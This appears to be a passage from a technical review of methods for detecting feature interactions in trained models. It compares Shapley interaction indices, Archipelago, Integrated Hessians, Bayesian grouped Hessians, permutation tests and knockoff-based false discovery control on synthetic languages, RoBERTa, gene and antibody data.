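They combined the measures with several baselines. A zero vector replaces absent brackets with an input that the network has never seen. The bracket-swap baseline changes round brackets to square ones and vice versa. Other baselines come from well-formed or corrupted strings, with the scores averaged over many samples. The last two columns of the table replace absent brackets with values drawn from the training data, either without regard to the brackets still present or conditional on them. These are the results for Dyck-2:

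| Measure | Zero | Bracket swap | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Sampled | Sampled, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 | – | – |
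| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | 0.554 | – | – |

The input Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.413.

The choice of baseline affects the results more than the choice between the two Shapley indices. In the table, the two indices differ by at most 0.08 when they use the same baseline, but changing the baseline shifts each of them by more than 0.4.

A network that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for all others shows why the bracket swap works. Swapping one bracket breaks the string, but swapping its partner too repairs it. The mixed difference for a matched pair is therefore $1-0-0+1=2$ when all other brackets keep their original values. For brackets from different pairs, swapping both leaves two mismatches, so the mixed difference is $1-0-0+0=1$. A bracket's mixed difference is therefore largest with its true partner. However, this baseline requires knowing the grammar,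 and Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it has no obvious equivalent for ordinary language.

Group ablation measures the change in output when both features take their baseline values. It does not subtract the features' separate effects, so it is not a measure of interaction, yet it does as well as the Shapley indices here. A matched pair is the only pair that can undergo the bracket swap without changing the network's output. The published formula would therefore rank the true partner last rather than first, so the ranking presumably uses the opposite sign. The result shows that finding the partner in this task does not require separating interactions from main effects.

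### Whether Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail"

Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to retrieve the correct interactions. This matches the results for Dyck-2 and palindromes, but on the identity language each method reached a perfect score with one of the sampled baselines:

| Measure | Identity, zero | Identity, well-formed | Identity, corrupted | Palindrome, zero | Palindrome, well-formed | Palindrome, corrupted |
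|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.472 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.472 | 0.999 | 0.917 |
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.505 | 0.693 | 0.535 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.356 | 0.439 | 0.717 |

Archipelago's results on the identity language follow from its use of group totals. If the baseline is a corrupted string, restoring the first two symbols makes the string well-formed and raises the output from 0 to 1, so the true pair gets a high score. If the baseline is already well-formed, restoring the two symbols leaves the output at 1, so the pair's total is zero even though the symbols still interact.

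Archipelago's error on Dyck-2 probably comes from how it merges pairs, not from ArchDetect's pair scores. For the ideal network with the bracket swap, the mixed difference of a matched pair is 2 in both of ArchDetect's contexts, which gives a score of 4. Brackets from different pairs get a score of 1, so ArchDetect alone would rank each bracket's partner first. But every bracket interacts with every other, because one mismatch anywhere makes the whole string ill-formed. Merging overlapping pairs can therefore put the entire string into one set, and the set's single score doesn't show which brackets match.

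Integrated Hessians has a different problem, because all the brackets change together on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The line never passes near the strings in which only one bracket differs, which distinguish a matched pair from an unmatched one. The points between two bracket symbols also do not correspond to any string in the training data. This may explain why the method found the partner more often with the bracket swap than with zeros, but less reliably than the Shapley indices did.

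The input Hessian scored 0.93 on the identity language, higher than any measure with a zero baseline, but close to or below chance on the other two languages. Testing on the identity language alone would have given misleading results for the input Hessian, Archipelago and Integrated Hessians.

### Dependencies in English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, a larger transformer that they had trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used sentences of at most 14 words so that they could compute the Shapley indices exactly. Since nobody knows which interactions the network should have, they measured how highly each word's interaction with its grammatical parent ranked. In "mixed the sugar", for example, the parent of "sugar" is "mixed".

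| Measure | Zero | Padding token | Words sampled separately | Words sampled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

They left out Archipelago because its disjoint sets cannot represent several words that share a parent.

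Most scores are above chance but far from 1. A low score could mean that the measure failed or that RoBERTa does not rely much on these grammatical links. A high score is also hard to interpret, because many English words stand next to their grammatical parents, so a measure that favoured neighbouring words would probably also score above 0.5. The scores correlated weakly (0.14) with the network's prediction of whether a sentence was acceptable.

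The effect of the baseline also reversed, with zero being the worst baseline for the Shapley interaction index on all three artificial languages but the best on RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that a zero vector is a more neutral input for RoBERTa than for the small networks. They call the broader difficulty of applying results from small tests to large models the "Attribution Generalisation problem" and consider it unsolved.

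### Substitution and gating

A measure can find the right pair of features without showing how they interact. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) illustrates this with logical OR and AND of two independent features, each "high" half the time. At the input, both features are high in the OR example, while $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low in the AND example. Absent features take random values from the data.

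| Quantity | OR, both high | AND, only $x_1$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 1 | 0 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed difference | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.125 | −0.375 |

In the OR example, $x_1$ has no effect in context because $x_2$ already makes the output 1. Oh calls this redundancy, or substitution. In the AND example, $x_1$ has no effect in context because $x_2$ prevents the output from being 1, which Oh calls gating. The two situations have opposite practical meanings, but the pair's interaction score is the same in both, and $x_1$ has the same effect in both, 0.25 on its own and zero in context.

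The two examples differ in the effect of $x_2$ on its own, which raises the output by 0.25 in the OR example and lowers it by 0.25 in the AND example. Oh's method therefore measures three effects for each feature: its effect when everything else comes from the data, its effect when everything else keeps its input value, and the effect of all the other features without it. If context weakens a feature's effect, the method labels the feature redundant when the others reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise. It also has labels for features whose effect context amplifies or reverses, features that act independently, and features with no relevant effect.

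Oh trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network on functions with known mechanisms. The table compares the method's labels with labels from the pair scores of k-SII. When computed only up to pairs, k-SII has the same pair scores as the Shapley interaction index, but it adjusts the single-feature scores so that all the scores sum to the model's prediction minus the baseline.

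| Information used | Overall accuracy | Redundant | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's three effects | 0.86–0.88 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| k-SII scores of $x_1$ and the pair | 0.49–0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the scores of all other features | 0.88–0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus the known partner's own score | 0.91–0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The accuracy of zero is expected, because a rule that uses only the scores of $x_1$ and the pair cannot distinguish redundancy from gating, as the AND and OR examples show. The scores of the other features provide the missing information, so anyone who already has a full set of Shapley scores can make the distinction about as well as Oh's method does.

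### Finding pairs on the true function and on fitted models

A study by Oh also tested whether measures find the right pairs of features, using eight functions of eight features, including products, XOR and a three-way product. The study first applied the measures directly to the functions, so any errors came from the measures. It then applied them to models fitted to noisy data from the same functions, so errors could also come from how well the models had learned the functions.

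Oh's pair score is the mixed difference with every other feature present, averaged over baselines from the data. The table gives local precision, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pairs that interact, where $k$ is the total number of interacting pairs. The comparison also includes exact Shapley interactions for trees, which the TreeSHAP-IQ algorithm computes.

| Model | Oh's method | k-SII | TreeSHAP-IQ |
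|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 | – |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.906 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 | – |

The methods hardly differ on the true functions. On fitted models, the dedicated indices are slightly more precise, and Oh acknowledges that the new method does not detect interactions better. The gap arises mainly for functions with several interactions, where sampling noise can hide the weaker ones.

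When Oh averaged the local scores over the test inputs, all three methods ranked the true pairs first for every function and model. The H-statistic also ranked them first for the true functions and random forests, but its precision fell to 0.54 on XGBoost and 0.15 on the neural network, probably because it tends to give high scores to tiny interactions between irrelevant features, which are common in fitted models.

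The choice of baseline also affected these results. In a version of the test with correlated features, drawing replacements from similar data points lowered the precision of Oh's method instead of raising it. On six real datasets, the same change noticeably changed the rankings of single features. The rank correlation between the two versions was about 0.8 for medical insurance but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California housing, where latitude and longitude are closely related.

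### What predicts agreement

None of these experiments tested an attention-based measure alongside the others, and only the 2020 and 2021 tests included Neural Interaction Detection. The experiments therefore don't show how weight-based, attention-based and model-agnostic measures compare on one network. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the materials for such a comparison, including networks with weights set by hand so that, for example, a yes-or-no feature determines how strongly another feature counts. However, it uses these networks to evaluate scores for single features, not for interactions.

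Measures that shared a test generally agreed more when the largest interaction was small. On Tsang and colleagues' function of pairwise products, every method had an AUC of at least 0.94, but with ANDs of 20 features the scores ranged from 0.50 to 1. The Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor also performed equally well in Janizek and colleagues' test, which contained only pairs. Part of the gap on the larger interactions came from sampling, so agreement also depends on whether the sampling budget allows accurate estimates.

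It matters just as much whether the measures estimate the same quantity from the same baseline. The two Shapley indices both average mixed differences, and they had similar accuracy on Dyck-2 whenever they shared a baseline. Archipelago's group totals could rank the true pair first with one baseline and near the bottom with another. Similar accuracy is only indirect evidence that two measures agree, because they can miss different pairs. None of the studies reports how often that happened.

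## Interactions in the model and interactions in the data

An interaction score describes one function, the trained network, but researchers often want to know about the process that produced the data. An interaction in the data is a matter of how the expected outcome depends on the features, and the network is only indirect evidence for it. In Oh's tests, pair scores that were almost perfect on the true functions became less precise on models fitted to noisy data.

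### How the two claims come apart

A network can learn an interaction from noise. Suppose two binary features have purely additive effects, so that the expected outcomes are 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both. We observe each case once, with some error, and get 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 2.2. A network that fits these four values exactly has a mixed difference of $2.2-0.8-0.9+0.1=0.6$, although the true mixed difference is 0. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$ and we average $n$ observations of each case, the false mixed difference has standard deviation $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, so it tends to shrink with more data.

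Correlated features cause a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose the outcome is $x_1^2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.99. A network that computes $x_1x_2$ has a mean squared error of only about 1% of the outcome's variance, yet it contains an interaction that is absent from the true function. If the outcome is instead $x_1x_2$ and the network computes $x_1^2$, the error is again about 1%, but the network misses a real interaction.

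Even a perfectly faithful measure cannot distinguish these cases. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, both processes produce identical data, so training gives the same network and the measure gives the same score. That score can be exactly right about the network, but it leads to the wrong conclusion about one of the processes. More data of the same kind does not help, because only observations in which the two features differ can distinguish the processes.

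A claim about an interaction in the data also depends on the scale of the outcome. Suppose two binary features each add 2 to the log-odds of a disease, starting from 0. The features do not interact on the log-odds scale, but the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which have a mixed difference of $-0.28$.

### Bayesian networks and grouped Hessians

An ordinary network gives each pair of features one interaction score, with no measure of the score's uncertainty. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2020), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead use a network with a probability distribution over its weights. They train it with dropout, which switches off random units, and leave dropout on afterwards, so each run uses a different draw of the weights. Scoring a pair on many draws gives a distribution of scores.

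Their score, the group expected Hessian, divides the data into $M$ groups of similar points, averages the mixed derivative within each group, and then averages the absolute values across groups:

$$\text{GEH}_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|A_m|}{\sum_k|A_k|}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A_m}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 g(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right]\right|,$$

where $g$ is the network and $|A_m|$ the size of group $m$. The number of groups trades missed interactions against false ones. Take $x_1x_2^2$ with features uniform between $-1$ and $1$. Its mixed derivative, $2x_2$, is positive in one half of the range and negative in the other. Suppose another pair does not interact, but its estimated mixed derivatives at 1,000 data points contain independent errors with standard deviation 1. The expected scores are:

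| Groups | $x_1x_2^2$ | Pair with only noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2, split at $x_2=0$ | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1,000, one per data point | 1 | 0.80 |

With all the data points in a single group, the positive and negative parts of the real interaction cancel, and it goes undetected. With one group per data point, nothing cancels, and noise scores nearly as highly as the interaction. Cui and colleagues cluster the data points into groups and increase the number of groups until the scores and ranking of the pairs stabilize.

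They count an interaction as significant if the mean of its distribution is more than two standard deviations from zero. This rule can fail because the score is never negative. If the average derivative in each of several equal groups varies independently around zero from draw to draw, the rule reports an interaction whenever there are three or more groups. In their simulation with eight features and seven interacting pairs, the score with 11 groups ranked the true pairs clearly better than Neural Interaction Detection (NID), a SHAP interaction score or lasso regression did, but a good ranking does not show that the cut-off is right.

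Cui and colleagues also prove that, for functions with bounded slopes, the total error in the scores is at most proportional to the network's prediction error. This bound cannot hold when each data point is its own group, because the function $\varepsilon\sin(x_1/\sqrt\varepsilon)\sin(x_2/\sqrt\varepsilon)$ never differs from zero by more than $\varepsilon$, but its mixed derivative reaches 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. Averaging over larger groups smooths out these oscillations. Even then, held-out accuracy measures the prediction error only in regions with data, and $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ differ mainly outside those regions.

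### A permutation test for genes

The Bayesian approach also needs a well-calibrated distribution over weights. Three of its developers later co-wrote *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* (Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2022), which describes the distributions that scalable training methods produce as poorly calibrated and uses a permutation test instead.

Their network condenses the SNPs of each gene into one hidden unit and combines the genes in later layers. The score for two genes is the average size of the mixed difference between their units. The paper calls it a Shapley interaction score, but it averages over uniformly chosen sets of features, which gives the Banzhaf index. To find out how large the scores get without interactions, Cui and colleagues do the following:

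1. Train a network whose output is a weighted sum of the gene units, so that genes have only main effects.
2. Subtract its predictions from the outcomes and shuffle the remainders among the people.
3. Add the shuffled remainders to the predictions, which keeps the main effects but scatters any interactions.
4. Train the full network on these new outcomes, record its scores, and repeat with other shuffles.

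Friedman and Popescu calibrated the H-statistic in much the same way. Older permutation tests shuffle the outcomes or use only the shuffled residuals. Both methods remove the main effects, so the network learns different gene units and its scores are too low for a fair comparison. In simulations, most pairs that did not interact appeared significant under these tests. The new test's false positive rate matched the nominal rate on data with main effects but no interactions.

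The test also gives some protection against false interactions caused by correlated features. If the outcome is $x_1^2$ and the network tends to represent it as $x_1x_2$, it will tend to do the same on the shuffled data. The pair's score will then not stand out from its scores on the shuffled data, but neither would the score of a real $x_1x_2$ interaction.

Cui and colleagues applied the test to 65 genes and three cholesterol measures in 424,389 people from the UK Biobank. They found 19 candidate interactions at a false discovery rate of 0.1, so they expected about a tenth of them to be false. They checked whether the interaction patterns learned from the UK data predicted the variation that main effects left unexplained in 4,620 people from a Finnish study. Nine candidates passed at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one.

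This is much better evidence about the data than a score from a single network. But the nine replicated interactions are not fully independent, since one gene pair appears for both LDL and total cholesterol, and LDL usually makes up about 70% of the total. They were also weak, increasing the explained variation by an average of 1.3%. The other ten may have failed to replicate because the Finnish sample was small.

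### Knockoff features, step by step

Another way to estimate false discoveries is to add fake features and count how often they appear in high-scoring pairs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, do this with a method called Diamond:

1. Create a knockoff, or fake copy, of every feature. The copies must not use the outcome, and exchanging any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the features unchanged.
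2. Train a model on the originals and the knockoffs together.
3. Score every pair, for example with Expected Hessians, and every single feature with a matching method.
4. Remove the part of each pair's score that the two single-feature scores and general biases of the features can predict. Chen and colleagues call this step distillation.
5. Rank the pairs by what remains, and choose the lowest cut-off at which the estimated share of false discoveries is within the target.

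The estimate in the last step comes from counting. Let $K$ be the number of pairs above the cut-off that contain at least one knockoff, $KK$ the number that contain two, and $R$ the number of pairs of original features. The estimated false discovery rate is

$$\frac{K-2\,KK}{R}.$$

The reason is that in a false pair with one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, the irrelevant feature is as likely to be a knockoff as an original, so we expect one knockoff pair for each false original pair. If both features are irrelevant, three of the four equally likely combinations contain a knockoff, and one of those three contains two. If there are $a$ false original pairs of the first kind and $b$ of the second, we expect $K=a+3b$ and $KK=b$, so $K-2KK=a+b$, the total number of false original pairs. For example, if 40 original pairs pass the cut-off along with 12 knockoff pairs, two of which contain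 only knockoffs, the estimate is $(12-4)/40=0.2$.

This argument does not cover pairs of relevant features that do not interact with each other, such as $x_1$ and $x_3$ in $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. Many scores are higher for such pairs than for random pairs because both features matter, while their knockoffs do not. Controlling these errors depends on distillation.

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on the ten synthetic functions from the original NID experiments. Each dataset had 20,000 samples, half for training, and 30 features, of which ten affected the output. They set the target false discovery rate at 0.2 and ran every test 20 times. Diamond controlled the rate with every type of model, including feed-forward networks, a transformer and tree-based models. Without distillation, the rate exceeded the target.

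They report power, the share of true interactions found, in charts rather than exact figures. It was highest for the feed-forward network and the transformer. Diamond found fewer interactions with a convolutional network, which is poorly suited to tabular data, but still controlled the error rate. Diamond tends to overestimate the false discovery rate, so it leaves out some interactions that it could safely report.

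In another test, which used deliberately poor knockoffs made by shuffling each feature separately, Diamond lost power but still controlled errors. If the simulated features were independent, as the description suggests, a shuffled copy is a valid knockoff, so the test provides little evidence about poor knockoffs of correlated features. With exact duplicates, valid knockoffs would be identical to the original features. Diamond could not tell a real feature from its knockoff, so it would have no basis for reporting an interaction.

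The permutation test from the gene study, combined with two standard corrections for multiple testing, did not control the false discovery rate in these experiments. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues checked its calibration on data without interactions. When some pairs do interact, shuffling removes those interactions, so the comparison networks have none that could raise the scores of other pairs. Pairs that don't interact may then look unusually strong in the original network.

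On data about gene regulation in fruit-fly embryos, three of Diamond's top five pairs with the feed-forward network were on a list of known physical interactions, as were all five with the transformer. The two permutation methods had none in their top five. Chen and colleagues also found pairs that seemed to interact only because both proteins interact with a third. Diamond cannot distinguish these from direct interactions, and it detects only pairwise interactions.

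### Planted interactions in immune receptor data

False discovery control limits how many reported interactions are wrong, but methods can still miss real ones. Minotto, Haff and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data*, measured how often seven methods found an interaction built into simulated data. They simulated antibody sequences of 15 amino acids and converted them into about 215 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain amino acid occupied a certain position. They then inserted a motif of two to four amino acids into some sequences and made it affect whether the antibody bound its target.

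They generated 100 datasets for most settings, with 1,000 or 10,000 sequences each. They compared NID with two lasso methods (glinternet and hierNet), three methods that search for logical combinations of features, and iterative random forests, which look for features that often occur together in decision trees. One of the logical methods, Bayesian logic regression, took so much computation that they tested it on only ten datasets.

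With a two-way motif in 20% of the sequences, most methods ranked the true pair first in more than 80 of 100 datasets, even with 1,000 sequences. Three-way motifs were much harder to find, and the lasso methods cannot represent triples. With 1,000 sequences, only Monte Carlo logic regression found the triple reliably. Performance improved with 10,000 sequences, but the random forest and logic methods still ranked the triple first more often than NID did.

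When a method missed the triple, it usually reported one of the triple's pairs. This is unsurprising for NID, because a triple never scores higher than its pairs at a single hidden unit. NID's advantage was that it ran about ten times faster than most of the other methods.

These results depend on a strong interaction. In the standard setting, the planted interaction was eight times as strong as each of five main effects. The table shows how often glinternet ranked the true pair first when Minotto and colleagues varied this ratio, using 100 datasets of 1,000 sequences:

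| Share of sequences with the motif | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 30 | 77 | 78 |
| 20% | 12 | 32 | 78 | 91 |
| 10% | 8 | 29 | 80 | 97 |
| 5% | 6 | 16 | 73 | 93 |

The other methods followed a similar pattern. An interaction no stronger than a main effect went unnoticed in at least 84 of 100 datasets.

Strong interactions were detected best when 10% or 20% of the sequences had the motif, not 50%. To find out why, Minotto and colleagues fitted models with and without the true interaction. When both amino acids in the motif had main effects and half the sequences contained the motif, the full model had an AUC of 0.98, and leaving out the interaction lowered this by less than 0.001. The main effects could almost completely replace the interaction, so a network could predict almost as well without learning it.

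In 45,361 real sequences tested for binding to the cancer-related protein HER2, 14 pairs appeared in the results of more than one method. This overlap makes it less likely that a quirk of one method produced these pairs, but all the methods used the same data, so errors in the data could have affected them all. Adding all the detected interactions to a main-effects model raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.89.

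### Accurate models that disagree

Models that predict equally well may still differ in their explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, then compared how the models' SHAP values ranked the features on test cases where all five predicted the same class. SHAP values estimate single-feature Shapley values and are not interaction scores.

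Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons.

According to a theorem in the paper, this gap stays above some positive number however much data there is, if the true function contains an interaction, meaning at least one pair of features whose mixed derivative is not zero everywhere. The argument is that a feature's SHAP value can depend on other features in a tree-based model that has learned an interaction, but not in a linear model, where it equals the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its mean.

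Thackshanaramana also claims that the gap disappears if the true function is additive or if the two classes of model can represent the same functions. But additive functions can produce a gap. If the outcome is $x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, a linear model gives $x_1$ no weight while a tree-based model gives it a lot. The experiments do not separate interactions from curved main effects. Agreement fell as the number of features rose, with a correlation of $-0.25$, but the number of features is only a rough stand-in for the number of interactions. A more direct test of the explanation would compare ordinary boosted trees with boosted trees limited to one split each, which cannot represent interactions.

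The "prediction-equivalent" models in the study give the same class labels, but one may assign a probability of 0.51 where another assigns 0.99. They are therefore different functions, and their SHAP values can differ even when each explanation is accurate for its own model.

Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the paper does not formally bound how the guarantee depends on interaction strength. The study covers only tabular data with two classes and relies mainly on SHAP. With LIME, another explanation method, the gap was 0.08 instead of 0.26. The theorem also does not explain why neural networks disagreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.55.

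### What retraining and new architectures can reveal

The same study also compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed would normally produce the same model. Thackshanaramana takes the result as proof that differences in training play no part in the gap, but the disagreement between neural networks is better evidence of what retraining can change.

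Retraining a network from new starting weights shows which interactions depend on chance in training. If an interaction appears in only some of the networks, either the data do not determine it well or the training does not find it reliably. But an interaction that appears every time can still come from noise in the data. In the example with four noisy observations, every network that fits them exactly has the same false mixed difference of 0.6. Detecting this error requires new data, as in the Finnish replication.

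Comparing architectures can show whether an interaction improves predictions. If a model that allows the interaction predicts new data better than an equally flexible additive model, that is evidence of the interaction in the data. If the two predict equally well, the interaction may be absent or too weak to detect, or main effects may be able to replace it almost completely, as in the antibody simulations. When two models disagree, one of them may be unable to represent the interaction.

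Neither approach can distinguish $x_1^2$ from $x_1x_2$ if the two features always vary together, but an experiment that changes them separately can. For two genetic variants, a biologist could test all four combinations, which gives the mixed difference of the process itself.
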